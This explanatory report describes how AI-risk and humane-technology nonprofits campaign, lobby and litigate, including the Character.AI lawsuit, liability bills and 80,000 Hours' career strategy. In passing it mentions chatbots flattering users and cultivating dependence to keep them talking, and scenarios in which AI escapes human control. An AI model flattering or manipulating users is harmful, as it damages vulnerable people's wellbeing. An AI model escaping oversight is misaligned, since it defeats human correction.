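# How humane-technology and AI-risk organisations campaign and lobby politicians

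## What are these organisations and what do they want?

Humane-technology and AI-risk organisations are non-profits that try to make artificial intelligence safer by persuading the public and pressing politicians. Most work in the United States and the United Kingdom. Humane technology serves its users' interests rather than capturing their attention or attachment, and its main advocate is the Center for Humane Technology, an American group. Campaigners use "AI risk" to mean the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, because people misuse it or lose control of it. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI and ControlAI were founded because of this risk. It also became the main concern of 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives career advice.

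Before 2023, humane-technology and AI-risk organisations mostly worked on different problems. They now sign some of the same declarations and meet the same legislators, but they ask for different laws.

### Two origins

The humane-technology camp began inside Google. Tristan Harris, the company's design ethicist, thought its products interrupted people too often, and made a presentation urging colleagues to respect users' attention. Misheva (2022), in *Center for Human Technology (CHT)*, dates the idea to 2013. The presentation went viral and started a movement called "Time Well Spent". Harris left Google in 2016 and founded the Center for Humane Technology in 2018 with two other technologists, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando, according to the Center's *About Us* page. Mark Zuckerberg adopted "time well spent" as a design goal for Facebook that same year, according to the Institute for New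 Economic Thinking's *How do you ethically steer the thoughts and actions of two billion*. The slogan's spread did not bring all the change Harris wanted, and the Center still campaigns against addictive social media design.

The Center for Humane Technology argues that a company that earns money from the time people spend on its product will design the product to take more of that time, whatever its engineers intend. The Center's *The Issues* gives red notification badges and infinite scroll as examples, and proposes changing the incentives to change the outcomes. When chatbots arrived, the Center applied the same reasoning to them. A chatbot that flatters its users and imitates a friend keeps them talking, and companies racing one another to release models have a reason to cut safety testing short.

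The AI-risk camp started from the technical problem of how people could keep control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and nobody has shown how to control it. On this view, even a careful company with good motives could cause a disaster. The Future of Life Institute has worked on extreme risks from new technologies since 2014. 80,000 Hours began in 2011 by giving general advice on doing good through a career, and later made AI its main focus.

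Events in 2023 brought the camps together. In March, a few months after ChatGPT's public release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. An early count put the number of signatories at over 1,100 (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Harris also signed. The Center saw generative AI as a second and possibly larger case of the race it had described in social media. The AI-risk groups suddenly had an audience for their warnings about a danger that had sounded remote.

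On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published the text that later campaigns quote most. Its single sentence calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". The signatories named in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement proposes no policy, which helps explain why both company chiefs and their critics signed it. Campaigners can fairly cite it as evidence that experts take the danger seriously, but not as support for any particular law.

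Two groups with definite demands, PauseAI and ControlAI, appeared in 2023. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutchman who had put his job on hold over AI risk, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. ControlAI has offices in London and Washington, and *ControlAI*, a company profile on the jobs site Built In, gives 2023 as its founding year.

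The camps still disagree about what kind of law would help. The Center for Humane Technology relies on liability for much of its approach, because a company that must pay for the harm its product does has a reason to build the product carefully. That can work where there are victims who can sue and a company that can pay. People who expect a superintelligent system to kill everyone want governments to stop it from being built, because nobody would be left to sue. The camps also differ in emphasis. The Center's *AI Legislative Guide*, written for politicians' offices, covers jobs, electricity bills, children and company accountability at length, and mentions catastrophe briefly under the heading of oversight. It asks for neither a pause nor a ban, although another of the Center's publications, *The AI Roadmap*, does call for international limits on AI.

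These organisations form alliances despite their differences. The Center, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 33 principles include denying AI legal personhood and holding executives criminally liable for certain grave harms. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists endorsers as far apart as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Because the declaration has so many principles, signatories can support all of it and keep lobbying for the few principles they care about.

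Some newer groups belong to neither camp. In June 2025 Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* described strikes by Hollywood writers and walkouts by Google staff as separate protests that had not yet become a movement. Humans in Control, which the researcher Vael Gates founded in the US in January 2026, tries to connect such protests. Its volunteers talk about scams, data centres and child safety in the same presentation as loss of control. In Britain, Pull The Plug's *About Us* asks the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out whatever they conclude.

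### From transparency to a ban

The mildest common demand is transparency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to publish their safety protocols and report catastrophic incidents. Companies can still build what they like under such laws.

Many groups also want whistleblower protection, because published protocols are of little use if staff who see a company break them are afraid to speak up. California's law includes some protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025. It would forbid retaliation against employees and contractors who report, among other things, a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety.

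Liability goes further because it makes developers pay for harm. The Center for Humane Technology wants legislators to define AI as a product, which would bring it under existing product liability law, and to give developers a duty of care, which would require them to guard against foreseeable risks. The Future of Life Institute asked the US Senate to apply a harsher rule, strict liability, to some AI development. Under this rule, which American courts apply to blasting with explosives, a developer pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution.

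The Center wants compulsory testing of AI systems before release, before they cause harm. SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, would have required large developers to test their systems. A bill in Congress, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would make frontier developers submit new models for tests of severe risks.

Some organisations want to pause or slow AI development itself. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. New training runs above a certain size would need the agency's approval, and PauseAI suggested a threshold of one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Above a much higher threshold, nobody could train a model without a guarantee of safety. This stricter rule applied to any model that had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 arithmetic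 operations in training, or was expected to outperform GPT-4. Frontier models passed that threshold long ago, and PauseAI has since dropped the comparison with GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety now asks for something similar in less specific terms. Its autumn 2026 campaign, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, which governments would enforce partly by tracking the specialised chips that frontier AI needs.

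The most far-reaching demand is a ban on superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* announced a statement calling for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban without these conditions. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, to outline a treaty that would forbid large training runs and restrict research.

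Calling a ban stronger than a pause is partly a convention, because a pause can cover more systems, even though a ban lasts longer. ControlAI wants narrower AI to continue, whereas PauseAI's 2024 proposal would have frozen general-purpose models far short of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban has exit conditions, which make it close to an indefinite pause on one kind of AI. The demands have clearly become stronger over time. The Institute took two and a half years to go from calling for a six-month pause to calling for a prohibition, and the Center for AI Safety went from a one-sentence statement with no policy in it to calling for a worldwide slowdown.

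The table runs roughly from the mildest main demand to the strongest.

| Organisation | Founded | Country | Main activity | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 2011 | UK | Career advice, job listings, podcast | No set list of laws; wants governments to make AI risk a top priority |
| Encode AI | 2020 | US | Youth-led state and federal lobbying | Transparency and safety laws such as SB 53 |
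| Center for Humane Technology | 2018 | US | Public education, policy advice, support for lawsuits | Liability, duty of care, compulsory testing |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | US | Research, public statements, advocacy | Global slowdown by international agreement |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Netherlands | Volunteer chapters, protests | Pause on advanced general-purpose AI by treaty |
| Humans in Control | 2026 | US | Recruiting and training volunteers | International agreement not to build AI that humans cannot control |
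| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | US | Policy work, company safety scores, advertising | Ban on superintelligence until science and the public agree |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | US | Research, treaty proposals | Treaty to halt work towards superintelligence |
| ControlAI | 2023 | UK | Briefing lawmakers, helping constituents write to them | Ban on superintelligence |

### How a campaign is supposed to produce a law

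In direct lobbying, an organisation's staff ask legislators or officials for a specific decision. In grassroots lobbying, the organisation asks members of the public to press legislators for one. An advertisement that only warns viewers about AI is neither, because it includes no request for a specific decision, though it may make both kinds of lobbying easier later.

Strategists also distinguish inside strategies, which work through relationships with decision-makers, from outside strategies, which change the public pressure on them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* says most movements use both. One expert whom 80,000 Hours interviewed strongly favoured inside strategies, and would rather a newcomer met 50 people in Washington than wrote 50 pages. PauseAI works mainly from the outside. ControlAI uses both strategies. It has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and helps tens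 of thousands of people contact their representatives.

Together, these methods imply a chain of steps. A campaign gets people's attention, perhaps through a video or a news story. Some of them become concerned, and some of those contact their legislator. The legislator sees that voters care and takes a public position, perhaps by signing a short statement written by the campaign. Legislators who have publicly committed themselves then have reason to sponsor or support a bill, and eventually to vote for it. Most people drop out at each step, so a campaign can reach a large audience without winning any legislators' votes.

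Campaigners disagree about what keeps public concern about AI from becoming political action. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that most Americans, Europeans and Australians already find the pace of AI dangerous, but the issue does not yet matter enough to them. da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, focus on politicians who privately agree but do nothing. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who told a PauseAI conference in Brussels that she shared its position but needed more public support. A single remark from a sympathetic politician is weak evidence, and they also mention a counterexample, the international moratorium on human cloning, which came about without a strong constituency behind it. They respond that companies and governments have far more to gain from continuing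 with AI than anyone had from cloning people.

Campaigns can also bypass the public and have staff brief legislators directly to influence their positions or a bill. Much of the work on SB 53 took this form. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced its predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024. Encode AI and other groups helped carry it through the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then appointed a panel, which recommended transparency and whistleblower protection. Wiener based SB 53 on that advice, dropping a requirement for outside audits along the way, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The coalition that lost in 2024 supplied much of the groundwork for the new law.

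## How does the Center for Humane Technology campaign?

The Center for Humane Technology reaches the public through films, talks and a podcast, and reaches politicians through lawsuits, bills and written advice. Its staff tell both audiences that incentives drive design and bad design harms people, so preventing the harm means changing the incentives.

After failing to reform Google, Tristan Harris came to believe that companies lack the right incentive to change, and that only outside pressure from policymakers, shareholders, the media and advertisers could bring real change. He set out this view in *Persuasive Technology & Optimizing for Engagement*, his testimony for a US Senate committee. "Time Well Spent" did win some changes from the companies. The Voices of VR podcast episode *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris* credits Harris with great success in getting Apple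 and Google to add screen-time tracking. But tracking only shows people how long they have spent on an app, and the app's maker still earns more if they stay.

The Center makes a slightly different argument about chatbots than about social media, where companies sell their users' attention to advertisers. In the Center's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, a podcast episode from spring 2026, policy director Camille Carlton argues that chatbot companies want long, personal conversations because the data help them improve their models, and the company with the best model is most likely to dominate the market. Carlton calls this a "race to intimacy". Harris thinks a company that dropped out would lose to one that carried on, so the Center wants laws that bind all of them.

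### Two films and a talk

*The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that Netflix released in 2020, took the argument to a mass audience. People who had built social media products explained what those products were doing to users. Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that Netflix had privately called the film its most popular documentary, at least of recent years. Netflix does not publish the numbers, so outsiders cannot check this. Harris thinks the film worked because viewers already suspected that something was wrong, and insiders confirmed it.

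Insiders also prompted the Center's turn to AI. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris says that people at the major AI laboratories called him in January 2023, before GPT-4 was released. They said the race between companies was out of control and asked him to use contacts in Washington to warn the government. Harris and Aza Raskin, another of the Center's founders, took the warning to the public that year in a talk called "The AI Dilemma".

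Raskin says on the Center's podcast that the two had wanted "a Day After for AI" since that talk. *The Day After* was a 1983 American television film that showed ordinary people in Kansas before and after a nuclear war. Harris explains its power through common knowledge. Americans and Russians must each fear nuclear war, know that the other side fears it too, and know that the other side knows they fear it. A film that both have watched can create this knowledge, and leaders can then negotiate without assuming that the other side wants to win no matter the consequences.

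The history does not fit the theory well. Harris says the film contributed to the 1986 Reykjavik talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, but he dates its showing in the Soviet Union to about 1989. If that date is right, the Soviet public cannot have shared the experience before the talks. The film may still have affected Reagan. In a more careful version of the story on the Center's podcast, it helped the president grasp the human stakes but was no "magic bullet".

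The Center hoped that the film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* would play this part. The producers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and the director of *Navalny* made it, and Harris, Raskin and the heads of several AI companies appear in it. It opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and later streamed on Peacock.

### From the cinema to the Human Movement

In its launch announcement, *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday*, the Center asked readers to take friends, family and colleagues to the cinema, talk the film over using a discussion guide, and then join the Human Movement, which the Center presents as a way of turning individual action into collective power. The slogan for these steps is "clarity creates agency", meaning that people who understand where AI is heading will feel able to change it.

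The Center's web page *The AI Doc* is for people who have already seen the film. Those who want to understand what needs to change can download *The AI Roadmap*, the Center's policy report, and those who want to take part can join the Human Movement. The page includes no membership figure or request to contact a legislator. The nearest public number is the "over 180,000" subscribers to the Center's newsletter, though subscribing involves no commitment to act.

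Harris and Raskin say more on their podcast about what members should do. Raskin asks American listeners to research the candidates in the 2026 midterm elections and demand that they take a position on AI, which he calls one of the most important things anyone can do. Harris wants politicians' phones to ring constantly with callers who refuse to vote for them until they stand for a "pro human future". The Center therefore asks people to contact politicians but doesn't tell them which bill to mention. Grassroots lobbying, as usually defined, involves pressing for a specific decision, so these calls don't qualify. A politician can also agree to be pro-human without promising anything.

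The other requests are even looser. Harris suggests boycotting unsafe AI companies, joining national dialogues about AI and telling chatbots not to flatter their users. Turning a phone's screen grey counts as part of the movement, as does a dance party where guests leave their phones at the door. Raskin includes putting the phone down on a plane to smile at a baby. Other staff suggest asking an employer's HR department about AI safety standards, or raising job losses at a town hall meeting. Because almost anything counts, nobody has to feel excluded, but it is hard to tell how big the movement is or whether it is growing.

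The boycott fits poorly with the Center's own argument. Harris praises customers who cancelled OpenAI subscriptions after a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and says Anthropic's downloads rose by "250%, or something like that" as a result. But Harris also says Anthropic is racing as fast as it can because it believes somebody less trustworthy would otherwise lead. Customers who switch from OpenAI to Anthropic may reward better conduct, but they do not slow the race.

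The Center's voter guide for the midterms gives five questions to ask a candidate, about regulation, jobs, company accountability, children and communities' say over AI. Each question comes with sample answers graded by colour. Green means the candidate understands the problem and has workable solutions, yellow means the candidate sees the problem but may not know how to solve it, and red means the candidate dismisses the problem. As a charity, the Center is not allowed to back candidates, so it grades sample answers and leaves voters to apply the grades to candidates.

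The Center's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms* is a companion guide for candidates. It covers much the same five issues as the voter guide, supplies wording for each, and advises campaigns to win voters' trust by declining donations from AI companies. Because the Center has written both the questions for voters and good answers for politicians, a candidate could use the supplied wording to score green on the voter guide without intending to do anything, although voters would at least have a public statement to hold the winner to.

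### The Character.AI lawsuit

The Center also tries to change incentives through the courts. In late 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its two co-founders and Google. Character.AI lets users hold long conversations with invented characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had become dependent on its chatbots and took his own life at 14. Garcia's lawyers argued that the app was a defective product, unsafe by design for ordinary consumers and children.

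The Center was an expert consultant to those lawyers, and its *Policy in Action* describes the work. Staff taught the legal team how the technology worked and how its design had contributed to the harm. They researched similar chatbots and concluded that Sewell's experience was not isolated. They helped shape the argument that competition to build ever more capable AI had led the company to release a product with few safeguards. They also raised the case with officials, including at the European Commission and at a conference for American state attorneys general. By June 2025, media outlets had covered the case more than 150 times.

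On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. The defendants had argued, among other things, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). Product liability law could hardly apply to a chatbot's output if that output were protected speech. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, called her analysis cursory and said that courts had for decades dismissed similar claims against other media.

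The ruling was a success for Garcia, but a limited one, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case asks only whether the plaintiff would have a valid claim if the alleged facts were true. Neither side has proved anything yet. One of Garcia's lawyers, Matthew Bergman, told Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that the court "did not pick winners or losers". He thought the most significant part was that Google might be liable as a component supplier, which matters for any company that provides a model for someone else's app.

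The Center called the ruling a significant precedent, although a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. It also wrote that the judge had "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping the founders in the case, but their position was still in dispute. A footnote to the Senate testimony of Garcia (2025) shows that in September her lawyers were opposing a renewed attempt by one founder, Noam Shazeer, to have the claims against him dismissed.

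Character.AI settled in January 2026 without a trial, according to *The last time corporations ruled everything, ordinary people changed it*, an anonymous campaign site. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and the case set no binding precedent on safety. The settlement probably does less to change incentives than a verdict would have, because other companies learn less about what they might have to pay.

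Lawsuits over social media have gone further. In March 2026 juries in California and New Mexico found Meta and Google liable for harmful, addictive design and for failing to protect children. Raskin had testified in one of the trials. Harris says this point came 13 years after he first saw the problem, and he uses that to encourage people who think changing AI is impossible. Carlton expects change to come faster with AI because the public has understood the harms sooner. Even half that time would be too long for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

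*Policy in Action* reports that seven states introduced bills on chatbots in their 2025 sessions, and says that this "directly reflects" a change in how people talk about AI, spurred by cases like Garcia's. The timing fits, since the bills came after Garcia's lawsuit and the press coverage of it. But legislators were writing so many AI bills of every kind that some would probably have dealt with chatbots anyway. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counts more than 1,000 AI bills across the United States in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. Statements from sponsors that they had acted because of the case would be good evidence for the Center's claim, but the Center names no sponsors and does not list the seven states.

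The case's effect on the seven states is plausible but unproven. There is better evidence that it reached Congress. Garcia testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 September 2025, and the Center cited the testimony of bereaved parents that month when it backed a new liability bill.

### Principles, bills and suggested wording

The liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, came from Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, and would define AI systems as products in federal law. The Center's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues that people harmed by AI have no clear way to get redress. Pete Furlong, the Center's senior policy analyst, thinks liability appeals to both parties because it avoids long lists of detailed rules. The bill was still a proposal in spring 2026. The Center also supports other people's bills. According to its list of publications,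 it joined 20 organisations in July 2025 to endorse Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill. It also opposed the attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

Liability is one part of *The AI Roadmap*, which the Center published in 2026 to answer the question the film leaves open. The roadmap has seven principles, and for each the Center proposes changes in social norms, laws and product design. The table pairs the principles with examples from the Center's staff.

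| Principle | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| AI should be safe and transparent | Testing before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers |
| Companies owe the public a duty of care | AI counts as a product, and its maker is liable for harm |
| Design should centre on human well-being | Chatbots that do not imitate people; no legal personhood for AI |
| AI should not automate away meaningful work | Taxes that favour employing people, apprenticeships, help for displaced workers |
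| Innovation should not cost people their rights | Limits on surveillance and on harvesting personal data |
| Countries should agree limits on AI | Coordination between governments, including treaties |
| Society should balance power over AI | A public say in how companies build and use it |

Furlong explains how the three kinds of change should reinforce one another. If people come to think of AI as a product, they will expect its maker to answer for its faults, as they do with cars. That expectation helps legislators pass a liability law. The law gives companies a reason to design safer products, and people who use those products then come to expect safety. According to Furlong, AI companies understand that it matters whether people see AI as a product, which is why they argue in court and in lobbying that a chatbot's output is speech.

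Harris names proposed laws after the films whose plots they would prevent. A "No HAL 9000" law would keep AI out of sensitive infrastructure unless somebody could verify that people can control it. A "No WALL-E" law would restrict products that wear down people's attention. The names are easy to remember, but the laws would still be difficult to draft. For a "No HAL 9000" law, legislators would have to define sensitive infrastructure and choose who decides whether a system is controllable.

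The Center publishes a more practical document for legislators, the *AI Legislative Guide*. Each of its five sections describes a problem, suggests how to talk about it and outlines solutions. In the section on accountability, the Center describes how AI products already help people commit fraud and make sexual images of others without consent, and how small businesses have to deal with chatbots that give their customers unpredictable answers. No binding rules make companies pay for these harms.

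The Center's wording uses no technical vocabulary, and a politician of either party could repeat most of it without embarrassment. A politician's office can say that a company should take responsibility when its badly designed product damages people's lives, and that this is "the kind of common-sense business practice we expect in America". It can also say that the era of "move fast and break things" has to end because the things being broken include workers' livelihoods and children's mental health.

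The proposed law consists of the Center's two standing demands, that AI be legally classed as a product and that developers owe a duty of care. Classing AI as a product would weaken the defence that Character.AI tried in Florida. A duty of care would let a court consider whether the developer should have foreseen the harm, and not only whether the user misused the product.

The guide suggests telling Americans that they do not need "vast, complicated regulation", only reasonable precautions and accountability for companies that fail to take them. This does not fit the guide's section on oversight, which calls for compulsory testing before release, independent audits and certification. Those could easily become a large body of rules. If an office used the suggested line to pass a liability bill, opponents might quote it against a later testing bill.

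### The charge of fear-mongering

Critics say the Center frightens people instead of informing them. *Center for Humane Technology*, an unsigned online primer, accuses the Center of "emotional overwhelm" and says it now uses the techniques Harris once condemned in Silicon Valley. An anonymous page is a weak source, but the complaint has some basis. In *The AI Doc*, Harris mentions friends working on AI risk who do not expect their children to reach high school. Viewers will remember this, but it gives them no way to judge whether the friends are right.

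On The Great Simplification, Harris conceded that warning about people who lose touch with reality while talking to chatbots could look like taking "six anecdotes" and calling them a trend. In response, Harris described receiving four or five emails a week, for a time, from people who believed that they and their AI had solved the world's problems. That is more than six anecdotes, but a famous critic of technology hears from an unusual selection of people, so the emails are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Harris's better answer was that the Center and others have founded the AI Psychological Harms Coalition, which collects records of such episodes from people willing to donate them and works with the University of North Carolina under ethical review. Donated cases cannot show how common the problem is either, but researchers can at least examine them.

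The Center also defends *The AI Doc* as balanced. Raskin says it puts the case for AI's benefits as strongly as the case for its dangers, and the company chiefs do get to speak for themselves. He is less balanced on the podcast, where he says politicians are either "pro human" or "pro machine" and adds that "it's very simple". Those categories leave out a senator who might vote against the AI LEAD Act out of worry that small developers could not afford the lawsuits. The Center has more to lose from oversimplifying than a group that only wants attention, because lawyers and legislative offices rely on it for expert advice.

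## What does 80,000 Hours ask people to do about AI?

80,000 Hours mainly asks people to change their jobs. It is named after the number of hours in an average career, and argues that people who want to do good should think hard about how they spend them. Someone worried about AI can read its articles, listen to its podcast, search its job board and apply for a free call with an adviser, all of which are meant to get them into work that makes a catastrophe less likely.

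In its strategy document, 80,000 Hours (2026) argues that some careers do far more good than others, and that in the most important fields a few people often account for much of the impact. It therefore recruits more selectively than a campaign that wants as many letters to Congress as possible would need to. It looks for unusually able English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who care more about how big a problem is than how close to home it is. By its count, only a few thousand people work on the risks of advanced AI, so one more good recruit could matter.

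This selectivity affects how the organisation spends money. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported spending $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The advertisements reached many people, but too few were the promising users 80,000 Hours wanted, so it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

By early 2026, 80,000 Hours had advised more than 7,500 people one to one, and more than 3,000 people had told it they had moved to higher-impact work because of its advice. Some of them would probably have moved anyway. 80,000 Hours uses a stricter measure for its headhunting service, which gives employers lists of candidates. By mid-2025, it had run 491 searches since 2023 and knew of 24 appointments in which its list had made some difference.

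### The turn to artificial general intelligence

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched careers in other areas, such as nuclear security and animal welfare. When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, 80,000 Hours sent its newsletter subscribers *Practical steps to take now that AI risk is mainstream*. The steps were all about work and study. Readers could go into technical safety research, information security or government, or, with care about the risks, take a job at an AI company. The article began with world leaders discussing AI, but it did not ask anyone to contact a politician. It said that governments might make the danger worse, and that probably fewer than half of readers should work on AI at all.

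In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would narrow its work and concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It made the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. It thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws on AI, so people who moved quickly could still influence them. 80,000 Hours already had an audience and a job board, and thought it could help more people influence those laws in time.

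80,000 Hours almost stopped researching careers unrelated to AI. It kept its old articles online but promoted them less, and it became more selective about the jobs in other causes that it listed on its job board. It continued to cover pandemics and nuclear war where AI affects them.

Some of its own community objected to the new direction. One forum member thought it valuable but wanted it to have a new name, with a smaller version of the old 80,000 Hours carrying on. The member argued that the organisation had spent thirteen years building trust and a high search ranking, and that no small project could quickly replace it for people who wanted advice on several causes. The member also argued that the change might be a mistake even for people who expect AGI soon, because if AGI is five years away, the world needs nuclear and biosecurity experts doing their best work now, including those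 who do not believe the forecasts.

A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site, and the site did not show how urgent its team thought AI was. The staff member also conceded that a narrower focus might lose part of the traditional audience, which could even reduce the organisation's effect on AI.

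The point about honesty is a good one, because an organisation that thinks one problem is far bigger than the rest misleads readers by listing it as one option among many. But it does not answer the worry about what other causes would lose. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists that 80,000 Hours cites, 59% of respondents named the organisation as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. The announcement pointed to other advisers, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, but admitted that other areas would become more neglected.

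The forecast behind the decision has since changed. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, as published on 80,000 Hours' own site, referred to "AGI by 2030" until January 2026 and now refers to the next decade. According to a footnote, 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period more than an even chance. This only slightly weakens the case for dropping everything else, because the argument about unsettled laws applies to either date. Some of the people 80,000 Hours listens to expect faster change. Qureshi (2026) interviewed Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the organisation, who in February had met forecasters with good records. Many of them put the chance that AI would begin automating AI research that year at about 10%.

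### AI in Context

The organisation now reaches its largest audience through YouTube. In July 2025 it launched AI in Context, a channel of long, cinematic documentaries about AI risk, presented by Aric Floyd. The first video dramatises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The second is about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler".

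The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It had 8.9 million by December 2025, and the second had 2.7 million. 80,000 Hours reported early in 2026 that the videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views respectively.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
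| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |

People spent more than twice as long watching the first video as they had spent on everything 80,000 Hours produced in 2024. But people who click on a YouTube recommendation are less likely to change career than people who have gone looking for career advice. The team guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a three-hundredth and a third as much as an hour of reading the website. On that guess, the first video cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of each hour of reading. Even the higher figure compared well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, but the range is wide mostly because so little is known about the value of a view.

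80,000 Hours wanted its videos to cause career changes, raise the standing of ideas about AI risk and motivate people to act. At the end of 2025, the team had not decided what it wanted viewers to do. It was counting views and hours, but had no good data on who was watching or whether they behaved differently afterwards. New subscriptions show that people wanted more videos, but not that they wanted to work on AI safety or press a politician about it.

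The third video, released in early 2026, was partly an attempt to fix this. It adapts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and makes a full argument for how people could lose control of AI. 80,000 Hours also built a web page to help viewers find their next step, depending on whether they needed more background, more skills or a list of openings. One forum member who liked the video asked for advice on how to help without working in AI safety, such as where to donate.

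### Advocacy as a career

Political campaigning fits most easily into 80,000 Hours' advice when it is a job. In May 2026 the organisation published a guide to such jobs, *Advocacy to shape the trajectory of AI* (Beard, 2026), which it later retitled *AI safety advocacy*. Beard argues that research on AI risk achieves little unless somebody gets the right people to act on it.

80,000 Hours divides AI advocacy into four kinds of work. Some advocates meet decision-makers, such as legislators, their staff or employees of AI companies. Others bring organisations together behind a shared position, so that a legislator hears the same request from several groups. Grassroots organisers get members of the public to call their representatives, join a protest or boycott a product. Communicators explain the problem to a general audience. One person may do several of these at once, but they need different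 talents, and someone who is good with a senator's staff may be bad at running a protest.

80,000 Hours argues that advocacy is neglected, partly because AI safety has historically attracted analytical people who prefer research. Researchers can train through fellowships, but advocates have no established equivalent. Advocacy groups told 80,000 Hours that they sometimes struggle to find great candidates. In a survey it cites, leaders in AI safety named advocacy as the part of the field with the fewest resources relative to its importance. Those leaders know where their organisations lack people, but they are less able to judge how much extra advocates would achieve, because the results of advocacy are hard to measure.

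According to 80,000 Hours, a good advocate can predict how a particular audience will react and can make a complicated argument short. Advocates also need to like people, put up with hostility and accept a small improvement when they wanted a large one. 80,000 Hours considers a job in government or in a legislator's office the most useful background, because people in those jobs have been the ones advocates try to persuade. Some advocates told 80,000 Hours that applicants overestimate how much technical expertise they need.

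The guide names seven organisations that readers might want to work for.

| Organisation | What it does |
|---|---|
| AI Policy Network | Lobbies the US federal government on national security, chips and loss of control |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Seeks federal rules on consumer protection and frontier AI; defends states' right to pass their own |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Works on national security, currently with an emphasis on chips |
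| Encode AI | Runs youth-led campaigns for state and federal laws |
| Future of Life Institute | Scores companies on safety; works on US, EU and UN policy |
| Secure AI Project | Develops and promotes state safety laws |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Files arguments in court cases and funds legal defence for whistleblowers |

PauseAI and ControlAI are not among the seven places 80,000 Hours presents as worth considering, although they do more than most to get ordinary people to contact legislators. 80,000 Hours does not explain the choice, so it need not be a criticism. But their absence leaves readers who like the description of grassroots work with few places to apply.

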